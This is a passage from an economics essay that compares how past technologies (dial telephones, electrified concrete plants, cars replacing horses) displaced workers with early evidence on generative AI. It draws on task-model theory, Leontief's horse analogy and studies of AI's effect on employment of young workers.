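Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for young women once they became easier to hire, which economists call reinstatement. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor who hired a stenographer to take notes, for example, created a job that was new to medicine, though stenography already existed. The evidence is indirect, and the same pattern did not appear for waitresses. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, but they could not rule out a fall of up to 10 percent.

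The adjustment also depended on where and when it happened. Employment did fall after the switch in cities that the Depression hit hardest, and cities with a lot of manufacturing, which mostly hired men, adjusted less well. Elsewhere, the timing helped because offices were already hiring the kind of women who had worked the switchboards. The share of women with non-farm jobs who did white-collar work rose from about 20 percent in 1900 to nearly 50 percent by 1950.

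Across the country as a whole, telephone exchanges took decades to automate. Inventors had a working automatic system in the 1890s, AT&T began installing such equipment around 1919, and its last exchange changed over in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to how many other parts of the business depended on the way operators worked.

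### Concrete plants in the Depression

Machines can also displace workers without creating a new product or eliminating an occupation. In the 1930s, concrete plants made much the same blocks, pipes and slabs as before, but used electric mixers and conveyors for jobs that men had done with shovels. Morin (2015) asked in *The Labor Market Consequences of Electricity Adoption* whether cheaper electricity led these plants to produce more or to employ fewer people.

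A local building boom could raise both the price of electricity and the demand for concrete, so comparing plants with cheap and expensive power would not answer this question. Morin instead used differences in how states generated power. Hydroelectric plants already captured about 90 percent of the energy in falling water, so they had little room to improve. Coal plants captured about 25 percent of the energy in coal and were getting better. Electricity prices therefore fell faster in states that relied on coal, for reasons unrelated to concrete. Concrete is also too heavy to ship far, so plants stayed near their customers instead of moving to where power was cheap.

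Morin digitized factory census records for 1929 and 1935 and matched 630 plants that appeared in both. Improvements in coal-fired electricity generation raised output per worker by about 36 percent and cut employment by about 21 percent. Total employment in these plants fell by 25 percent, so electricity could explain around four-fifths of the loss. Plants passed the savings on in lower prices, and their profits did not clearly change.

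Morin concludes that firms adjusted by cutting jobs and not by raising output, but the claim about output is less certain. If output per worker rose by about 36 percent and the number of workers fell by 21 percent, output must have risen by roughly 7 percent. The direct estimate also shows an increase, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Whatever the true figure, the extra sales were too small to save the jobs. Cheaper cars had brought in millions of new buyers, but cheaper blocks led few people to put up buildings in 1933.

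There are other reasons for caution. Hydroelectric states tend to be mountainous, and the Depression may have affected them differently. Dams also use a great deal of concrete. Leaving out plants within 50 miles of a dam under construction gave a similar figure for jobs, but it removed much of California and made the comparison less reliable. The 630 matched plants are a minority of the about 2,500 that filed returns in 1929, and the study can't count jobs lost where a plant closed. It also doesn't follow the workers, so it doesn't show whether the men who lost their jobs found others.

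### Comparing the five trades

The table sets these cases beside the teamsters, whose own outcomes come from the linked census records.

| Trade | Speed | Did growing work want the same kind of worker? | Where the new work was | People already in the trade | People who would have joined later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamsters | Number down 58% in 20 years | Partly: trucking needed little schooling but favored the young | Trucking and garages nationwide, car factories near Detroit | About one leaver in ten drove a truck or tractor; older men often became laborers | Many new jobs, but no estimate of the effect on employment |
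| Hand-loom weavers | Pay collapsed in the 1820s; number down 75% in 25 years | No: mills hired women at lower pay | In mills, away from the cottage | Pay fell far below a laborer's | Unknown; average wages lagged for decades |
| Dressmakers and milliners | Number down 66% in 20 years | Partly: factories wanted sewing, not fitting | In clothing factories | Unknown | Young women stayed away; what they did instead is unknown |
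| Telephone operators | Young operators down 50–80% at once in each city; about 60 years nationally | Yes: offices and restaurants hired young women | Usually the same city | Older women often stopped working; others moved to worse-paid jobs | No measurable fall in employment, except where the Depression was worst |
| Concrete workers | Number down 25% in six years, mostly because of cheaper electricity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

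The car looks lucky in that it is the only one of the five cases where the new technology itself created far more jobs than the old trade lost, and many of those jobs were open to people with little education. The power loom and the dial telephone also had large markets, but they needed few workers of the kind they displaced.

The car seems to have affected people already working in the horse trades much as other machines affected workers in the trades they displaced. Wherever researchers have been able to follow such workers, most did not move into work that the machine had created, and the older ones did worse. Their age seems to have made more difference to how they fared than the growth of a large new industry did.

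The case of the telephone operators suggests that workers in a displaced trade don't always need a successor industry. In the 1930s, young women found work in offices and at lunch counters, in jobs the telephone had not created. It seems to have been enough that other employers were hiring people like them. The cities with the deepest slumps suggest how much that hiring mattered, and so perhaps do the concrete plants, whose customers had stopped building. If trucks had become common in 1930 instead of 1920, teamsters might have fared much worse.

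### Why people remember some trades and not others

These five cases are a small sample and were not chosen at random. Selection bias arises when cases enter a sample for reasons related to the outcome being studied. People tell the story of horses and cars partly because the car industry became enormous. If cars had replaced horses but needed hardly any workers, the episode would probably be less famous, and fewer people would use it to predict the future of work.

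Selective memory can make new industries seem to follow displacement much more often than they do. Suppose, for illustration, that machines displaced 100 trades and a large new industry followed in 30 of them. If writers remember 80 percent of those 30 but only 10 percent of the other 70, they will remember 24 cases where a new industry followed and seven where none did. From those cases, they would conclude that new industries follow about three-quarters of the time, when the true figure is 30 percent.

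Dressmakers lost more jobs than teamsters in the same two decades, yet they rarely come up in arguments about automation. England's hand spinners were a much larger group. Allen writes that by 1770 wool spinning employed most of the women in the country, working at home. Spinning machines eliminated that work within a few decades, and families that had relied on a wife's earnings had to live on a farm laborer's pay, eating potatoes and porridge instead of bread and beef. Cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, but Allen describes weaving as men's work. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett still found Cotswold villages where the women had no work because the spinning had gone.

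Disasters can also be easier to remember. Hand-loom weavers are famous because they suffered so visibly, and a reader who knew only about them would be too gloomy about displaced workers. Researchers also favor cases they can measure. Feigenbaum and Gross could date each city's switch to the month, and Morin needed an industry that stayed near its customers. If a machine took over a tenth of the work in fifty occupations, researchers would have no vanished trade to study and no obvious date to start from.

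A fairer sample would start with a complete list instead of a set of stories. A researcher could take every occupation in the 1910 census, pick out those that had lost at least half their workers by 1930, and follow the people in them through the linked records. The list would include teamsters, hostlers, coachmen and dressmakers, as well as trades that few people now remember. It would also include bartenders, who lost their jobs to Prohibition, so the researcher would still have to work out which trades had declined because of machines.

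## Economic theory: why horses lost their work and people did not

Displaced weavers and telephone operators could nearly always do some other kind of work, even if it paid badly or meant leaving town, but displaced horses could not. Much of the argument about AI and jobs is over whether people will still have other work they can do or will end up like the horses. Economists have a model that helps distinguish these possibilities.

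### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a list of tasks. Making and selling a shirt, for example, involves designing, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and selling. Either people or capital, meaning machines and software, can do each task. Automation moves a task from people to capital. Other inventions add tasks to the list, and people do some of these better or more cheaply than machines.

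They measure the demand for labor by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers. It equals value added (sales minus the cost of materials) multiplied by labor's share of it. Technology changes the wage bill mainly through three effects:

change in demand for labor = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

The productivity effect is the extra demand for workers in the remaining tasks when cheaper production raises output. Displacement is the loss of old tasks, and reinstatement is the gain of new ones.

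A hypothetical hauling company has value added of $100 a day and 100 equally valuable tasks, and people do 60 of them. In the simplest version of the model, labor's share of value added equals its share of the tasks, so the wage bill is $60. A machine then takes over ten of the tasks.

| What happens | Value added | Labor's share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | $100 | 60% | $60.00 |
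| The machine saves little money | $105 | 50% | $52.50 |
| The machine saves a lot | $130 | 50% | $65.00 |
| The machine saves a lot, and ten new human tasks replace ten old machine tasks | $130 | 60% | $78.00 |

Once the ten tasks have gone, value added has to grow by 20 percent to keep the wage bill the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the one in the second row "so-so technologies" and think they threaten wages more than brilliant machines do. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced staff without serving customers much better.

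Before cars replaced horses, horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced hand labor on American farms. Between about 1850 and 1870, as these machines spread, labor's share of farm value added fell from 33 to 17 percent. Demand for labor across the economy still rose. Work moved into industry, where labor's share was higher, and new factory jobs helped raise industry's labor share from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890.

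Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effects for the American private sector since the Second World War. The figures are percent a year.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth of the wage bill per head | +2.5 | +1.33 |

New tasks made up for nearly all the lost ones in the earlier period, but only half in the later period. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated this indirectly. They took the change in labor's share in each industry, subtracted the part that wages and the cost of capital could explain, and counted the remainder as displacement if it was negative and reinstatement if it was positive. Anything else that lowered labor's share, such as weaker unions, would therefore be counted as automation.

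### A coachman and a horse

A coachman drove and looked after a private family's carriage. In the task model his horse counts as capital, so switching to a car replaced one piece of equipment with another, and a person still did the steering. Instead of feeding, grooming and harnessing horses, many paid drivers in the early years changed tires and repaired engines. Cheaper travel also increased demand for drivers. In the 1910s the number of paid motor drivers grew by far more than the number of coachmen fell.

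The model doesn't cover everything that happened to the hired driver. Many families stopped paying for one because the owner could drive. The owner, not a machine, took over the steering and did it unpaid, as motorists later did when they pumped their own fuel at filling stations.

Horses, considered as workers, experienced displacement without the other two effects. Trucks and tractors took over pulling, which was nearly all the work horses did. Americans travelled and shipped far more than before, but engines did the extra pulling. New tasks appeared, such as tightening nuts, pumping gasoline and arranging car loans, but horses could do none of them.

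### Why canals and railways had helped

Horses had done very well in two earlier transport revolutions. A horse towing a boat on a canal could move about fifty times as much as one pulling a cart, so some people in eighteenth-century England expected canals to put horses out of work. But cheaper transport led people to send more goods, and demand for horses held steady or grew.

Railways looked more dangerous to horses' work, and they did put some coaches out of business. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one did by 1833. A coach owner who foresaw "annihilation" in 1831 was right about his own business. But the number of horses working in English transport roughly quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Trains needed carts at both ends of the line, as they did in America, and growing cities needed horse-drawn buses and trams. Edgerton (2008)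 points out in *The Shock of the Old* that the huge horse-drawn city of 1900 was new, not a leftover from before the machine age. Horses also became more expensive. A London railway company paid £54 17s in 1872 for the kind of animal it had bought for £44 10s five years earlier, according to *Horse drawn society* (2008).

The number of farm horses in Great Britain also rose, from 940,000 in 1871 to 1.09 million in 1901, then fell to 784,000 in 1931, according to Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census*.

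The locomotive complemented the horse because a locomotive could not deliver a parcel or plow a field, work that trucks and tractors could eventually do. Someone in 1900 looking back on two centuries of steam engines would have had good reason to think horses would keep their work, and could not have predicted their replacement from that record.

### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, is the economist most associated with applying the story of horses to people. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used horses to explain why rising output per worker doesn't show that workers are becoming more useful. If a farm district brings in the same harvest every year while tractors replace its horses, the harvest per horse rises steadily and is highest just before the last horse goes.

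He set out the full analogy in a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He wrote that computers could in principle replace anyone who worked by following specific instructions, and he thought a displaced worker was no more certain than a displaced horse to find a job in another industry. He argued that wage cuts could delay automation, just as farmers could put off buying a tractor by cutting their horses' oats. But the delay would be temporary, because tractors would keep improving and rations could be cut only so far.

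*Humans could go the way of horses* (Edwards, 2026) points out that its title, the best-known version of Leontief's remark, was later shortened from a longer sentence. In the original, Leontief said he expected people to become less important in production. He did not think they would share the horses' fate, because they can reason and vote. "Human beings are not horses," he had written in 1979. He expected voters to choose shorter working hours and payments to top up wages.

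Leontief was wrong about the near future. He argued that until the 1940s, Americans had absorbed labor-saving machinery by working less. The average week in manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42, and then stopped falling. He concluded that machines would now cause unemployment instead, and in 1982 he wrote in *Scientific American* that unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next. The unemployment rate was above 10 percent from September 1982 until June 1983. It later fell to 5.5 percent or lower in the late 1980s, the mid-1990s, the mid-2000s and from February 2015, as the economist Timothy Taylor shows in *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2016). Taylor thinks Leontief was closer to the truth about inequality, and notes that Leontief wrote very little about new industries.

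A study of office automation that Leontief wrote with Faye Duchin had a related flaw. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, found that it combined rapid automation with an existing government forecast of demand, which did not allow for people buying more as office work became much cheaper. In the task model's terms, the study included displacement but left out much of the productivity effect. Clerical workers had grown from 12 percent of employed people in 1950 to 19.6 percent in 1980, and Hunt and Hunt saw no persuasive evidence that clerical employment was about to fall significantly, although the number of typists had dropped by 23 percent in the 1970s.

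These failures don't refute the analogy, because a prediction in 1831 that horses were finished would also have been wrong for most of a century. They do show that the analogy doesn't help predict when people will lose their work. Forecasts of milder effects also rely on a comparison with the past. Edwards reports that two Goldman Sachs analysts expect AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs and raise unemployment by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak. They base the first figure on the past relationship between productivity gains and job losses, so it holds only if AI behaves like earlier technology, an assumption Leontief doubted.

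### Comparative advantage and the cost of a horse

Economists often answer Leontief with comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other output to do that task than anyone else would, even if it is worse at every task in absolute terms. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth used this idea to conclude that most workers would still have useful tasks to do. They called it nonsensical to imagine machines with both an absolute and a comparative advantage in every activity.

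The logic is right, but horses had a comparative advantage too. Suppose that in a day a horse can plow one acre or haul five ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Each acre plowed means five fewer ton-miles hauled by the horse, or ten fewer by the tractor, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing.

A farmer with one horse and one tractor has three acres to plow and can sell any spare hauling. The tractor alone would need three-fifths of the day for the plowing and could haul 20 ton-miles in the rest of the day. If the horse plows one of the acres, the tractor has time to haul 30. The horse therefore adds ten ton-miles of hauling a day.

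Whether a farmer keeps a horse depends on the price of hauling and the cost of the horse. Suppose a tractor costs $5 a day, a horse costs 60 cents a day, and competition pushes the price of hauling down to the cost of doing it by tractor. Then a new tractor comes out that does twice as much for the same $5 a day.

| | First tractor | Better tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor's daily capacity | 5 acres or 50 ton-miles | 10 acres or 100 ton-miles |
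| Price of a ton-mile | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Extra hauling if the farmer keeps the horse | 10 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles |
| What the horse earns | $1.00 | 50 cents |
| What the horse costs | 60 cents | 60 cents |

The farmer keeps the horse in the first case and sells it in the second, although the horse can plow just as much in both. Its comparative advantage is also the same, because the better tractor still gives up ten ton-miles of hauling for every acre it plows.

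Cheaper feed could postpone the sale. If feed is half the cost of the horse and its price halves, the horse costs 45 cents and is worth keeping until tractors improve a little more. Hay did become much cheaper, but feed was only part of the cost, and tractors did not lower the cost of stables, veterinary care or the time the farmer spent grooming and harnessing.

In *What would "peak human" look like?*, Brad DeLong objected that Mokyr and his coauthors never discussed the horse. He says someone could have written the same reassuring sentences about horses a century ago, and they would have been false. In his view, people did better than horses because every earlier machine needed steering and supervision that only a human brain could provide. That reason for optimism no longer holds if computers can do this work.

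The two sides are closer than this suggests. Mokyr and his coauthors allowed that the government might have to top up some workers' wages and provide more food, housing and health care, so they were not promising that everyone's work would pay enough to live on. Comparative advantage alone implies only that there is something useful for each person to do, and the pay for it could still be less than the person's rent.

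Few people in rich countries earn close to bare subsistence, so most wages could fall a long way before reaching the point horses did, where their work no longer covered their upkeep. People would probably leave work well before then, because pensions, benefits and family support raise the lowest wage they will accept, and minimum wages limit how little they can be paid. The other big difference is that breeders raised fewer horses when demand fell, whereas the number of people doesn't adjust to what employers need.

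### Tools and owners

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did. One is that people and AI are imperfect substitutes. If they were perfect substitutes, AI would replace people at the same rate in every task, so an AI that could replace ten software engineers could also replace ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. If the rate varies, people and AI can specialize, and each person produces more goods as the amount of AI grows. Tabarrok thinks engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses.

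The history doesn't support that. Engines and horses were imperfect substitutes for decades, and farmers with early tractors still needed horses to cultivate corn. The tractor in the example above is also an imperfect substitute, worth five horses at plowing and ten at hauling, and the horse still loses its work. Tabarrok partly concedes this, accepting that goods can become so cheap that people earn less while producing more.

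Tabarrok also argues that people can use new technology and horses could not, because a horse can't drive a tractor. This is partly true, but horses did gain from equipment for a long time. The canal boat multiplied what one horse could move, and the reaper gave horses work that men had done by hand. Equipment stopped helping horses when it no longer needed anything to pull it. People differ from horses because they can learn entirely new tasks, as when a stable hand became a mechanic. That advantage lasts as long as people learn new tasks sooner, or do them more cheaply, than machines.

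The remaining reason is that people will own the AI systems and spend the income on things that other people make. Horses owned nothing, and the people who profited from tractors did not spend the money on horse labor. Leontief had made a similar point about a prosperous Iowa farm, where fifty years earlier the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. Machines cut the family's hours and perhaps the value of its labor, but the family was richer because it owned the machines.

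Taylor replies in Conversable Economist that about 90 percent of that family's neighbors had left farming by then. The families who kept their farms shared in the gains as owners, but hired men who lost their jobs did not. Tabarrok's argument likewise shows that someone will have the money to spend, but not that a displaced worker will be among the owners.

Tabarrok lists ways the argument could fail. Robots might become good but fairly expensive while AI stopped getting smarter, so that machines replaced many workers without making the economy much richer. This would be so-so technology on a large scale. Or AI might supply a new kind of good, such as status goods in a virtual world, that people can't make but spend most of their income on.

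### Albrecht's lower bound

Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, uses Leontief-style input-output accounting to trace spending to the workers it pays. The price of a cup of coffee, for example, pays a barista, a roaster, a trucker, a farmer and the people who built the truck. Demand for human labor depends on how much people spend, which products they buy, and how much labor goes into each product. It would reach zero only if every product lost all the labor in its supply chain.

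Albrecht then imagines that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy, including software, law, medicine and logistics. The other 15 percent of spending goes to things such as elder care, live performance and skilled trades, in which labor makes up at least 30 percent of the cost. Labor's share of income is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the 15 percent share of spending, which Albrecht assumes. The calculation shows what follows if a human-intensive sector survives. It gives no reason to think one will, so it isn't a lower bound on what AI could do. The share could be 5 percent, or shrink every year.

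It also leaves open what anyone would earn. Albrecht puts labor's share at 55 percent in the industries that use the least software and 67 percent in those that use the most. The table starts from an assumed current share of 60 percent and shows how much total income, adjusted for prices, would have to grow to keep the wage bill the same.

| Spending that stays human-intensive | Labor's share of income | Growth in total income needed |
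|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.5% | 13-fold |
| 10% | 3% | 20-fold |
| 5% | 1.5% | 40-fold |

A 13-fold increase takes about 88 years at 3 percent growth and 27 years at 10 percent. Albrecht is right that pay can rise while its share of income falls if the economy grows fast enough, but it matters whether the growth or the automation comes first. If AI took over most tasks in ten years and income only doubled, the wage bill would fall by 85 percent, and everyone from the automated sectors would be competing for jobs in the remaining ones.

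Defining the horse's fate as a fall to zero is also strange. By Albrecht's own figures, farms in 1960 still had about 11 percent as many horses and mules as the whole country had in 1920, but few people would say that horses had escaped replacement.

The industries that spend the most on software pay a larger share of their value added to workers than those that spend the least, and government forecasters expected the number of software developers to rise 17.9 percent between 2024 and 2034. This suggests that software has so far added to what people can do in those industries. Future technologies may not have the same effect. In 1890 the cities with the busiest railroads needed enormous numbers of horses, but trucks later replaced them.

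### Will people keep paying for people?

Much therefore depends on whether spending on human work keeps pace with income as people get richer. Philip Trammell, whose essay "Is labor a luxury in the long run?" Albrecht summarizes, thinks it probably will not. A luxury here is something that takes up a growing share of spending as income rises. If a household's income doubles from $100,000 to $200,000 and its spending on live music, handmade goods and personal care rises from $15,000 to $36,000, human work is a luxury for that household because its share has risen from 15 to 18 percent.

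Trammell accepts that this might happen at first and gives several reasons why it might not last. AI will keep inventing new products that compete for the same money. Going to a concert takes time away from entertainment that AI may have made better. The rich will also spend money on beachfront land and other scarce things. And as machines get cheaper to build, a growing part of income may go into building more of them. Trammell compares human work to original Coca-Cola, which once had half the soda market. Its share fell below 20 percent as Diet Coke, energy drinks and bottled water appeared, although many people still liked it best.

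The Coke example shows how a favorite soda can lose market share even if people like it as much as before. But its sales can still rise if the market grows enough, so the example supports a fall in labor's share of income better than a collapse in wages.

Albrecht describes an opposing view from Alex Imas, who expects richer people to spend more on "relational" goods, whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. In experiments, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others could not buy it, even though nobody would know they owned it. Exclusivity raised the value of human-made artwork by 44 percent and AI-made artwork by 21 percent. Albrecht also cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who credit rising incomes with more than three-quarters of the long shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services, and changing prices with less than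 a quarter.

Art is close to the most favorable example for Imas's argument, because buyers care who made it. A premium in an experiment also doesn't show what share of their lifetime income people would spend on such things. The shift to services is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may have bought more banking, repairs and medical care for the results, which only people could provide at the time. Self-service filling stations spread when Americans were far richer than they had been in the 1920s, which is a small sign that people don't always choose human service as they get richer.

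Leontief accepted that people move their spending toward services, and thought this would hide the effect of automation for a while. In his view, though, the shift has to slow once services make up 70 or 90 percent of output, and after that the full effect of any automation within services would be visible.

### How suddenly the horses went

The horse analogy has become popular again partly because of *Horses*, a short talk by Andy Jones posted in December 2025. Jones, one of the first researchers hired at the AI company Anthropic, says that engines improved steadily for two centuries without horses noticing, and that 90 percent of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

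The official counts don't support that figure. The number of horses and mules on farms fell 59 percent from 1930 to 1950. If another two million had lived off farms in 1930 and none in 1950, the total would still have fallen only 63 percent. Even measured from the peak in 1918 and 1919, the number on farms had fallen about 70 percent by 1950.

Jones also says that 93 percent of the 25 million horses of 1920 were gone "not very long after". But farms in 1958 still had 13 percent as many horses as in 1920, so a 93 percent fall must have taken more than 38 years.

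The decline in the number of horses sped up, from 24 percent in the 1930s to 46 percent in the 1940s and 58 percent in the eight years after 1950. Before the decline, steam had greatly increased the demand for horses. The record therefore fits a long delay followed by an accelerating fall better than a sudden collapse. A worker in a similar position would have had more warning than the talk implies.

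Jones also gives evidence from his own job. In 2024 he and other early employees answered about 4,000 questions a month from new hires. Six months after Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began to answer some of them, the number of questions Jones received had fallen by 80 percent, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month. Demand for answers had risen more than sevenfold as they became easier to get, but the extra work went to the software, as extra hauling had gone to trucks. This is one man's account of one task at a company whose staff were unusually likely to use AI, and answering questions was only part of his job. Still, it shows software displacing people from a task within months, which is faster than horses were ever displaced.

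### What the car era had, and what AI could remove

Every car and truck needed human brains to drive and repair it, which is DeLong's point, and this need accounts for much of the new work. Driving became the largest of the new motor occupations. AI could remove the need for drivers. A self-driving truck still needs people to load and repair it, but if it can replace the driver, cheaper freight will create more trips without more driving jobs.

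The engine could take over almost any work that involved pulling, but it could not sell insurance or type letters, so people had the new tasks that cars created to themselves for years. In the task model, reinstatement depends on people having the advantage in a new task. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention that some new tasks suit capital from the start. An AI system that can learn many kinds of work might take over a new task almost as soon as it appears, so new work would create few new jobs. How long people keep a new task to themselves could then matter more than how many new tasks there are.

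Displaced people could also move into work that the car did not affect. Similarly, young women in the 1930s found office and restaurant work after the dial telephone eliminated their switchboard jobs. These moves depended on machines affecting one trade at a time. If AI automates accounting, customer service and legal research in the same few years, the fields that displaced workers would usually move to will be cutting jobs too. Hospitals, building sites and restaurants might still be hiring, but the outcome would depend on how many people they could take and how soon robots could do the physical work.

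Strong demand is the condition AI seems least likely to remove, since even more people may buy cheap AI services than bought cheap cars. As with cars, though, extra sales will help workers only where people still do part of the job.

The people who built cars could also buy them, because most people's income came from wages. If labor's share fell to about 4.5 percent, the owners of the machines would have most of the buying power. People would still have the vote, which Leontief thought was the real difference between them and horses. They could use it to tax the machine owners' income or to spread ownership more widely, though the task model does not predict whether they would.

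## Employment data from the first years of generative AI

Economic theory leaves open whether people will get the new work that AI creates, but employment figures now provide some early evidence. By late 2026, generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text or code on request, had been in wide use for almost four years. The clearest change so far is that American firms are hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work AI can do. There is no sign of widespread job loss. Evidence of new work is weaker, though some new work may not appear in the statistics yet.

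### How fast AI has spread, compared with cars and trucks

Americans could buy cars from the mid-1890s and trucks from about 1900. At the end of 1919, there were six cars for every 100 people, or about one for every four households. In 1929, there were 19 for every 100 people, or about three for every four households.

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with other technologies by counting time from the first usable product. For AI, they start with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI introduced in February 2019. Few people outside research used it, so the table also includes a count from ChatGPT.

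| Technology | Start | Later use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Mid-1890s | About one for every four households, 1919 | About 24 |
| Cars | Mid-1890s | About three for every four households, 1929 | About 34 |
| Trucks | About 1900 | More paid motor drivers than teamsters, 1920s | 20 to 30 |
| Personal computers at work | 1977 | 46% of workers, 1993 | 16 |
| Internet at work | 1995 | 42% of workers, 2001 | 6 |
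| Generative AI at work | 2019 (GPT-2) | 45% of workers, mid-2026 | 7 |
| Generative AI at work | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 45% of workers, mid-2026 | 3.5 |

By these measures AI has spread much faster than the car, but the measures are not directly comparable. A Model T cost a factory worker many months' pay, while AI runs on phones and computers that people already own. A worker who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up an email may also count as a user, just like one who has AI do half the job. Companies have adopted AI more slowly, and only 24 percent of American employers used it for any purpose in October 2026.

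We also can't tell from a technology's wide use when job losses will come. Cars outnumbered horses in New York traffic counts by 1912, but teamsters' pay did not collapse until 1920, and most of the decline in their numbers came later.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by three Stanford economists that first appeared in August 2025. They used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. The 2026 update follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The economists ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then divided the ranking into five groups.

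Employment in the whole sample rose about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed group of occupations it rose about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

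The gap is large for young workers but small for the economy. About 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups. Workers of that age made up about 7 percent of the sample, so the missing jobs equal roughly 0.9 percent of everyone in it. Between 1910 and 1930, teamsters fell from 1.38 to 0.47 percent of employed men, also a drop of about 0.9 points, but over twenty years. The comparison assumes that AI caused the whole gap, which the study doesn't establish.

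The difference in young workers' employment between exposed and unexposed occupations came from hiring rather than firing, since the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both. The teamsters' trade also lost its young entrants first, but young men seem to have avoided it because it was threatened, which should push pay up. If employers are instead holding back on hiring, pay should come under downward pressure. Base pay has so far shown little response in either direction.

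The effect of AI on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on conversations with its model Claude, sorted by whether the user handed over a task or worked on it together with the software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 10 percent more for each additional standard deviation of hand-over use in their occupation. The effect was steadily smaller for older workers. Among workers over 40, occupations with more collaborative use had slightly faster job growth. The pattern fits the distinction between substitutes and complements, although the data cover only one company's users, and Claude did the sorting.

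#### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as facts about employment, not estimates of what AI caused. To test other explanations, they compared the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI and adjusted for differences between them. The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points, for two samples of firms.

| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
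|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for education shrinks the gap by half or more, far more than any other adjustment, and chance could explain what remains. One explanation is that young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, and that exposed occupations employ many of them. Another is that AI is good at exactly what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The study also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts somewhat against the first explanation.

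Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, call the AI explanation flawed. Fortune (2026) reports that critics have instead blamed rising interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so it can hardly have caused a decline that was already under way.

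The Stanford team answered in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports in a monthly update, *Canaries Dashboard*, that in July 2026 young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs was lower than a year earlier for the 34th month in a row. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab accepts part of the critics' argument in its own *Canaries Dashboard*. With the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and other factors probably drove the earlier part.

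The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations, and the employment gap for young workers is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in a summary of their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that much of the difference is in education, health care and public administration. A study in Denmark, cited by Esposito and Zhang, found that AI adoption had no effect on earnings or hours after two years, and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent.

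Interest rates can explain a slowdown in 2022 much better than they can explain a gap that was still growing in mid-2026. AI is therefore a plausible cause of the gap's later growth, but it could account for well under half of the 19 percent.

The age pattern is the reverse of the car era's. Trucking and the car factories favored young men, and older teamsters were more likely to end up as laborers. So far AI has made it hard for beginners to get hired without displacing experienced workers. Ford could hire newcomers because most of its jobs needed little training, but the simple, checkable tasks that employers used to give new graduates are among those AI does best. A young person who can't get a first job as a programmer has more years left to learn something else than a 55-year-old teamster had. But firms that hire no beginners will eventually run short of experienced programmers.

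### Call centers

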